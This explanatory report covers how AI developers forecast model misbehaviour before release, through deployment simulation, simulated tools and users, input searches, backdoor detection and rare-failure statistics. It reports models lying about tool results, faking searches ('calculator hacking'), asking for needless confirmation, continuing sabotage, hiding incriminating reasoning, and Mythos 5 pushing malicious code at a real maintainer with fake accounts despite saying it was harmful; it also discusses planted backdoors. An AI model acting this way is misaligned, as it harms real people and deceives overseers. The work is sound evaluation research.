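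People are harder still to reproduce, since the overseer has no copy of the customer who will write to the agent tomorrow. Markets combine the reactions of many people, including their reactions to the agent. If an overseer tests a trading agent on last year's prices, the prices stay the same however much the agent sells, whereas a large sale on a real exchange would push the price down. The overseer can also run other AI systems if they are copies of the same model, but usually has no access to the weights of another company's agent or to the instructions its owner has given it.

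The overseer is also part of the environment. If an agent deletes customer records in a simulation, the company will probably change the agent's instructions or block the command before release. This protects the records, but nobody learns whether the forecast was right, because the released agent faces conditions that the simulation did not include.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences using a scheme from robotics, where engineers have long trained machines in simulation. What the agent observes can differ, as when real users make typing errors. The available actions can differ, as when the real system has several tools with similar names. The environment can respond differently, with timeouts or incomplete data that never occurred in the simulation. Finally, the measure of success can leave out things that matter in real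 use, such as delays and fees.

In one of their examples, GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese that the software needed in English. A simulation in which every user wrote in English would not have shown this increase, even if its tools were perfect copies of the real ones.

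### Replaying one response

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by replaying a single response. Suppose they have a recording of an older model fixing the leap-year bug and want to know what a new model would do. They can give the new model the recorded history up to step 3, in which every reply is real, and see what it does at step 4. If the new model also rewrites the date module, the recorded confirmation still fits and the replay can continue. If it edits the test instead, there is no recording of what happens next, so the overseer needs a simulated environment to continue the run.

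Replaying many histories gives an estimate of how often the new model misbehaves:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\; \pi_{\text{new}}(B \mid h)$$

Here $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the share of recorded histories that are $h$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(B \mid h)$ is the probability that the new model's next response contains the misbehaviour $B$. The true rate after release depends instead on $D_{\text{new}}$, the distribution of histories the new model encounters, because people may bring it different requests and its own earlier answers will have shaped the conversation. Stopping after one response keeps errors from building up over many invented replies, but the overseer learns nothing about what follows that response. Even one response can depend on the environment, since a chatbot may search the web before it answers.

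In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of this method, which it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues started with recent ChatGPT conversations that software had stripped of identifying details. They picked user messages at random, deleted everything after each one and had the unreleased model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers used the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. An automated audit also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour beyond those 20. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations and compared the rates with the forecasts.

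The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, Codex, software that connects to the models directly and conversations with attached files, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

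### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the real rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the difference was much smaller, with replay correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

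Replay also gives a forecast of the rate itself. Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality, as this selection shows (all rates are per 100,000 responses):

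| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The real rate of lying about tools more than tripled, which no one could have predicted from the old model's record. Replay gave an impressive forecast, predicting the new rate to within 5%.

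Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay suggested that this behaviour had almost disappeared, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Overall, replay was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that replay was better). The score measures how improbable the observed counts were under each forecast, so a few large misses on common behaviours can outweigh many small successes. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the assumption of no change hard to beat. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at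 least 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

That split makes replay look better than it should, because nobody knows which rates will change until the model is in use. A forecast of no change is also wrong by definition for the behaviours that changed most. Before release, an overseer has only replay's predictions of a big rise in one behaviour and a big fall in another, and has to decide how far to trust them. In this study, replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its prediction that calculator hacking would fall by more than 80% was badly wrong.

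The evidence against using Challenging Prompts to estimate rates is also weaker than it first looked. Replay's estimates were initially closer than those from Challenging Prompts for eight of the nine kinds of disallowed content, but the researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it reduced the eight to six. They made the correction after seeing the results and do not treat the comparison as confirmed.

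The audit for new misbehaviour succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. That behaviour was fairly common, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the test setup differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, after its release. Let $F$ be the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the rate when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own conversations, and $R$ the real rate. Then

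$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

The ratio $F/S$ compares the same model in the same test setup on two sets of conversations, so it measures the effect of changing the conversations. The ratio $S/R$ compares the same model on its own conversations in the test setup and in real use, so it measures the effect of the setup. These effects can cancel. If the older conversations halved the forecast and the test setup doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

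The setup mattered more, especially for the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. So most of the calculator hacking error arose even though the overseer had the right weights and, in the second replay, the right conversations.

The outside world explains only part of this. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to sample responses and the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed the mismatch. Sampling software is part of the policy, so the overseer was running a slightly different policy, which a company can correct with careful engineering. It is harder to correct for web pages that have changed since the original conversation.

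The small effect of the change in conversations is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only months apart and people used them for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if a new model can do something its predecessor could not. If a chatbot gains the ability to book flights, for example, no old conversations will include requests to change a booking. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, so the forecast depends on which weeks are replayed.

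Older public conversations give some idea of how much the histories matter. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing what they wrote. Replaying about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and an outside researcher could replay them with any model available through an interface.

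The method was much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors for the six misbehaviours most closely connected with agents, including calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as errors for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

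### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one run. To replay the run exactly, the overseer would need every file, server and website as it was at the time, which is rarely possible. They could connect the new model to the live systems instead, but it might then leak secrets or delete data during the test, which is meant to find out whether it would do such things.

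OpenAI's answer is to have another model invent the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, chosen from those for which the company had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, took over the agent's part, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original run, so it could return the recorded reply when the new model made the same call, including any errors and timeouts.
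- In an isolated container, it had the code as it stood at the time of the run, and it could execute commands there and report the real result.
- A database of calls and replies from other runs let it look up what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

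This is a large improvement, but it does not mean that the simulation is almost perfect. A judge at chance has found no difference, but a better judge might. Since the judge and the simulator were based on the same model, the judge may have overlooked mistakes that model tends to make. An average can also hide rare failures. If the simulator went obviously wrong in one run in 1,000, and the judge noticed every time, the figure would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. An overseer worried about rare misbehaviour might care about those runs in particular.

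As a more direct check, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 itself in the simulated environment. Its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The recorded run helps most when the new model does what the old one did. If the new model does something else, such as contacting a server that the old one never used, the simulator has little to copy and must invent more. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable for new behaviour, which is what the overseer most wants to know about. Running commands in the container partly solves this, because any command that needs only the code will give the right result.

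OpenAI still uses the method. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Anthropic's graders, this comparison is more reliable than an estimate of either model's true rate. But the overview also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did for some behaviours in the June study, part of the drop may come from misbehaviour they missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a note added six days after the release, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

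### How well models imitate tools

Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions about simulated tools. *CM2* (2026), which describes a way of training agents with simulated tools, cites a 2025 project called Simia as evidence that powerful models can imitate tools faithfully from a description of each tool and the history of the run. Training, however, requires less accuracy than forecasting. An agent can learn to book flights from a simulated airline whose replies are only plausible, but an overseer estimating how often the agent will book the wrong flight needs replies that occur with roughly the right probabilities.

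*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of individual replies. The researchers gave seven models 400 problems drawn from 167 small software systems. Each problem contained the system's current state, the code of one of its tools and a call to that tool. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data, and the researchers ran the real code to check. The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting the models reason first raised the lower range only to between 19% and 25%.

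In a larger set of problems, accuracy was 53–81% when the call made one change but only 1–6% when it made five. These scores are somewhat harsh, because a single wrong value counts as a failure and some values, such as the exact time a task was completed, can't be worked out from the code. But that doesn't explain all the mistakes. In one problem, the data listed a task as in progress and the call marked it as complete. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made up an unfinished task that had to come first.

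Many of the simulator's errors would show up only if a later step used the wrong data. For four of the seven models, in at least half of the failures on calls that made three or more changes, the reply was exactly right and only the stored data was wrong, so an agent would see a normal confirmation. The benchmark does not measure this delayed effect, because it supplies the correct data before every call. In a long simulated run, where the simulator must track the data itself, the error at each step would depend on earlier mistakes. The value of $\varepsilon$ measured on single calls could then be too low for the bound.

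Simulating a tool with ordinary code can work better. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested this on 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. The researchers reconstructed the app's state before each call so that the real and simulated tools started from the same point. The paper reports that its simulated tools scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of similarity to the real replies. The baseline tended to produce generic error messages where the real server gave specific error codes. An agent may well respond differently to "something went wrong" than to a code for a particular missing permission.

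### How well models imitate people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The people were brief and sometimes rude, and often left out information the agent needed. Of their messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the participants, some features became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

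A more capable model is not necessarily better at imitating a person. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable connection between capability and quality of imitation outside OpenAI's GPT models. They cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues in which better assistants did not make better simulated users. They also cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues, which found that giving the simulator a profile of the user brought its results closer to human ratings.

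The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent's success rate on shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of the difference between the simulated and human results may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on later attempts.

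The simulated customers also represented some people worse than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulation can be reasonably accurate for one group of users and misleading for another, and an overseer who checks it against only one group will miss the difference.

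Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. When a new model is about to replace an older one, replaying recorded conversations provides another source of human behaviour, because the messages came from real users who were sometimes impatient or left out details. But those users were replying to the old model, so once the new model writes something different, their next message has to be guessed.

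## Untested situations: one run answers for one input

Even with a perfect copy of the environment, an overseer would learn from each run only what the model does on that run's input.

Suppose an agent repaired the date module when a user reported the leap-year bug. That run shows how the agent handled one input, but the claim that it repairs the faulty code whenever a user reports a bug covers every possible bug report. As with the chess engine's sacrifices, one bad run refutes the general claim, but honest repairs prove it only if the overseer has tried every possible report.

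Nobody can try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of 100 tokens is

$$(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens. Computers running the model a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them. Almost all of the possible inputs are gibberish, but if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{100}$ would remain. A coding agent's context is often thousands of times longer than 100 tokens, which makes the number of possible inputs far larger.

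A few checks can sometimes support a general conclusion about a huge number of cases. For the cellular automaton rule 110, 128 checks are enough to rule out one pattern for every starting row, because each cell's next value depends only on the cell itself and its neighbours. Nobody has a comparably short check for a language model's behaviour, because its next token can depend on every token in its context.

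### When tested inputs can speak for untested ones

In practice, overseers assume that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of some behaviour on input $x$, and let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs, by some measure of how much they differ. The assumption is that

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\, d(x, x')$$

where $L$ limits how fast the behaviour can change. If the agent never cheats on a tested input, it cheats at most 1% of the time on every input within a distance of $0.01/L$, so one tested input speaks for all of them.

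It is hard to find a measure of distance that makes this true. If distance is the number of tokens that differ, "Do not delete the old backups" and "Do delete the old backups" are one token apart, but an obedient agent will do opposite things. $L$ must then be about 1, so the formula allows any behaviour on an input one token away from a tested one.

Measuring distance by meaning is more promising, but models can also respond differently to requests that people consider equivalent, as Qwen3-Next-80B did when users wrote in Chinese instead of English.

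In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well similar scenarios predict a model's behaviour. They ran 12 models on nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and on new scenarios that an AI model wrote from descriptions of the original situations. The correlation between a model's behaviour in the new scenarios and in the originals averaged only 0.14, where 1 would mean that the new scenarios perfectly predicted which original situations produced worse behaviour. Showing the scenario writer the original questions did not help (0.11).

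In these tests, the average behaviour of other models on the original questions was a much better guide (correlation 0.53) than the model's own behaviour on similar inputs. Better scenarios might have been more predictive, and the result varied between tests. For misaligned behaviour by agents, the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.56 and the other models only 0.30.

Some inputs differ mainly in what has already happened, so a test that always starts with an empty history doesn't cover them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has placed models in the middle of tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

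A random sample of real requests supports conclusions about the average request without any assumption about similarity. But it gives little information about kinds of request missing from the sample, and there may be many. If 30 yes-or-no features of a situation affect what a model does, they can combine in about a billion ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk from misalignment that affects everything a model does. It argues that the expected harm is low, but lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

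### Inputs nobody thought of and inputs nobody can write down

An overseer may fail to test an input because nobody thought of it. UK AISI used to give models internet access during hacking exercises so that they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the testers did not anticipate that a model would use this access to target real people. They could have simulated that situation beforehand if they had thought of it.

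Other AI models can help people think of such inputs. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an automated search for harmless-looking instructions that lead a computer-operating agent to do damage. A model first examines the state of the computer and a typical run. It then proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and a small change to the instruction that would make this harm more likely. The software discards proposals that are unrealistic or openly harmful, runs the agent on the rest and uses the results to revise the wording. This helps overseers find inputs they might not have thought of, though the search still starts from harms that the proposing model can think of.

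In other cases, the overseer knows what kind of input to test but cannot produce one. Suppose a model would misbehave only after seeing the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying, but finding the pair may take far more computing power than anyone has. The overseer could know the number, the rule and all the weights, and still be unable to trigger the misbehaviour.

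True records of future events raise the same problem. An overseer can write a fake newspaper for March 2028, which is a good test if the model looks only at the date. But if the model checks the publisher's digital signature, it may treat the fake differently from the real newspaper, which no one can obtain before that date. Similarly, an overseer can test how a model would respond to the solution of an unsolved problem by showing it a false solution, but a model that finds the mistake may respond differently than it would to a correct one.

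Someone could in principle type any of these texts today, since each is a possible sequence of tokens, but they don't know which one to type. The overseer can get the newspaper's text once it is published, but the deployed model may receive it that same morning.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions have exceptional inputs that no efficient search can find, even with full access to the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows this for certain kinds of classifier.

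### Changing what Mythos 5 had been told

The incident behind UK AISI's report led to an unusually thorough attempt to find out what a model would have done in a different situation. In July 2026, UK AISI was running a hacking exercise in which models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. They ran the exercise 122 times, 43 of them with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

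In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This left open whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The original run contained only one history, so it could not settle this. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues wrote different histories and ran the model on them (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

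In long runs, the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the investigators produced one for the moment just before the model submitted its code. They corrected misleading words, such as replacing "personas" with "people", and then made up to 16 further edits, most of them to state or suggest that the target was real and outside the exercise. In separate edits, they wrote that the model was on the live public internet, that the account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the tools' replies using information from the original transcripts, so nothing Mythos 5 did reached the internet.

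The investigators ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, counting preparations as well as attempts. They then added a section to tell the model that the targets were real and out of scope, and that it should not attack them. With that section, the model continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

These results show how the assumption of similarity can work and how it can fail. The sixteen edits, each a piece of information, can appear in up to 65,536 combinations, and 225 runs can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But the investigators chose the edits at random, and the rate of attack hardly changed, so the untested combinations would probably have given similar results. The next edit, an explicit instruction, stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, so anyone who had extended the earlier pattern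 to it would have been badly wrong.

The experiment tests a model already well into an attack, with fake accounts in place and the attack still on its list of next steps. It does not show whether Mythos 5 would have started if the user had told it from the beginning that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits on a task would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might give them more weight. The invented replies probably do not explain the result, since Mythos 5 considered whether its tools were simulated in only 9% of these runs.

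To find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to this one history, the investigators used an AI model to create 100 other scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking exercise with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They ran eight models and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
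|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

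The original attack was clearly not a one-off caused by an unusual history. The figures for individual models are less certain. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its attack rate might have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the tools' replies were fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would do with real ones. Newer Anthropic models may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test.

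The models in the last two rows have the same score but may behave differently in untested situations. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so the model might attack where there are fewer of them. Opus 5.5's reasoning gives less reason to expect that. This comparison assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects why it acts, which the investigators could not verify.

### Asking the model instead of running it

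Simulating a long task takes much more work than asking the model to assess a proposed action. Järviniemi and colleagues did both, starting from the same edited summaries. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task from such summaries, it still attacked.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had also said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

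Mythos 5's answer also depended on when it was asked. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the investigators asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A model that reviewed the tool outputs found evidence that the maintainer was linked to the exercise in only one of the 25 runs, and evidence against a link in 18. An overseer who asked only once, at the beginning, would have received a more accurate answer than Mythos 5 gave while it was acting.

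Asking a model about an action gives it a different input from putting it in a situation where it has to act. The investigators suggest that Anthropic's training may have had less effect on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but they did not have enough information about the training to check this.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models also predict their own behaviour poorly in less dramatic situations. They asked models how often they would do various things, then compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it could see the exact test questions. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly more with the model's behaviour, at 0.28, and the other models' answers about themselves correlated more still, at 0.35. Models therefore seem to rely on general knowledge of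 AI systems, with no special insight into their own behaviour. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The largest models did no better at recognising which tendencies were their own. In tests of agents, however, the models saw only the start of the task, so some of their mistakes may have occurred because long interactions are hard to predict.

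*AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did on everyday tasks, such as handling a user's conflicting requirements. The descriptions matched a model's most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Asking a model what it would do can suggest what to test, but an overseer who can run the model in the situation has little reason to rely on its answer.

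### Searching for inputs with the weights

All the experiments with Mythos 5 involved changing text, which is also possible through an interface if the provider allows it. Someone who holds the weights can use gradients to search for bad inputs more systematically.

The overseer chooses an output to look for, such as the beginning of a reckless answer, and calculates a loss $\ell$, which is lower when the model gives that output a higher probability. Inside the model, each token $a$ corresponds to a list of numbers, $e_a$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at that position changes the loss by approximately

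$$\Delta \ell \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position, which is two million replacements for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000. The estimates are rough because changing a whole token is a large step, so the search program runs the model on some of the most promising candidates, keeps the best and repeats.

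*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a search of this kind on models trained on reckless advice with a method meant to keep them from giving it in ordinary use. At each step, the program tried 64 replacements in a 20-token system prompt. The search made versions of Gemma and OLMo give reckless advice again, but not a version of Qwen. The Qwen model still gave such advice when explicitly asked for it, so a failed search is weak evidence that no bad input exists.

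Many researchers test search methods on backdoors, in which someone has deliberately trained a model to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. Because they know the trigger, they can check whether a search finds it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several methods on small models. The best one recovered short triggers well. Others found the single token "mb" in only some models and did much worse with the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". The researchers could not test one method on "mb" because that token was not on its list of candidates.

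An overseer can sometimes find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two small models and ranked every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. The method failed on eight models trained to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first at some places in those weights, but an overseer who did not already know the trigger could not tell which places to trust.

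How an exception got into a model also affects whether an overseer can detect it. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended cryptographically hidden exceptions to language models. By contrast, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot hide an exception this well merely by labelling training examples according to a secret condition. For the attack to work, the training procedure must learn the condition from those examples, so an overseer with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure to obtain a detector for the condition.

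Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. When the secret condition was learnable, both the attack and the overseer's reconstruction succeeded. When it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. But the overseer needs examples that set off the behaviour, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative ones, so the result is most useful after an incident or a successful search has produced some. The overseer may also know the condition without being able to meet it, as with the 617-digit number.

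Changing the model's activations directly can avoid the need for an input. In principle, if an overseer could find the internal numbers that represent a newspaper's signature as genuine, they could set those numbers by hand and see what the model does next, years before the real newspaper exists. But this might put the model into a state that no input could produce, and misbehaviour in that state would reveal nothing about real use.

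A cruder method, activation fuzzing, adds random noise to the activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested it alongside other methods on models trained to conceal something, such as a secret word. Writing the start of the model's reply for it was highly effective, and worked even better when combined with fuzzing or a request to reveal the word in another language. Neither writing the start of a reply nor asking in another language requires the weights.

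Tools for interpreting the activations also helped, but less. In an earlier draft of the paper, they had seemed unrealistically effective on the model with the secret word, because it had been trained without unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. Once the researchers mixed ordinary chat into the training, internal signs of the secret appeared in only a fraction of runs, so an overseer who examined a single run could easily have found nothing.

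## Rare behaviour: how many runs are needed

The number of runs an overseer needs depends on how often the model fails. Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation contains a certain failure. The overseer tests $n$ conversations, drawn at random from the same mix that users will produce. Each has a probability of $1-p$ of going well. If the runs are independent, all of them go well with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

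$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 10 million:

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost 100% |

A company that tests this model on a million conversations will probably see no failures. If it then releases the model, there will probably be about 100 failures in the first billion conversations with users.

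A clean test still sets a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. This gives the rule of three: if there are no failures in $n$ runs, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After a million clean runs, the limit is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The test also does little to distinguish this model, which would pass 90% of the time, from one that never fails.

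Measuring the failure rate takes more runs than detecting the failure. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, the overseer needs to see roughly 100 failures, which takes a billion runs.

A person or an automated grader also has to recognise each failure. Williams and colleagues say that coverage in OpenAI's deployment simulation depends partly on sample size and partly on auditing. If an automated grader recognises only half of all failures, the overseer needs 60 million runs for a 95% chance of catching one. If the grader also wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, those runs will produce 600 false alarms and about three correct ones.

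OpenAI's simulation can measure failure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages. If each conversation has one message, that is 50 times the failure rate in the example. For rarer failures, OpenAI still needs tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

### A test as large as the deployment

With equal compute, the overseer can run a billion test conversations before a deployment of a billion. They should see about as many failures as users would have, around 100 in the example, and can try to fix the cause before release. The number of failures in deployment may differ if users' conversations are not independent, for instance if someone posts a prompt that triggers the failure and thousands of people copy it.

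Equal compute is much less reassuring when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Let $x$ be the expected number of catastrophes in the deployment. A test of the same size is clean with probability $e^{-x}$, and the deployment has at least one catastrophe with probability $1-e^{-x}$. The chance that a clean test precedes a catastrophe is therefore

$$e^{-x}(1-e^{-x})$$

This is at most 25%, reached when $x$ is about 0.7. To keep it below 1% whatever the true rate, the test would have to be about 37 times as large as the deployment.

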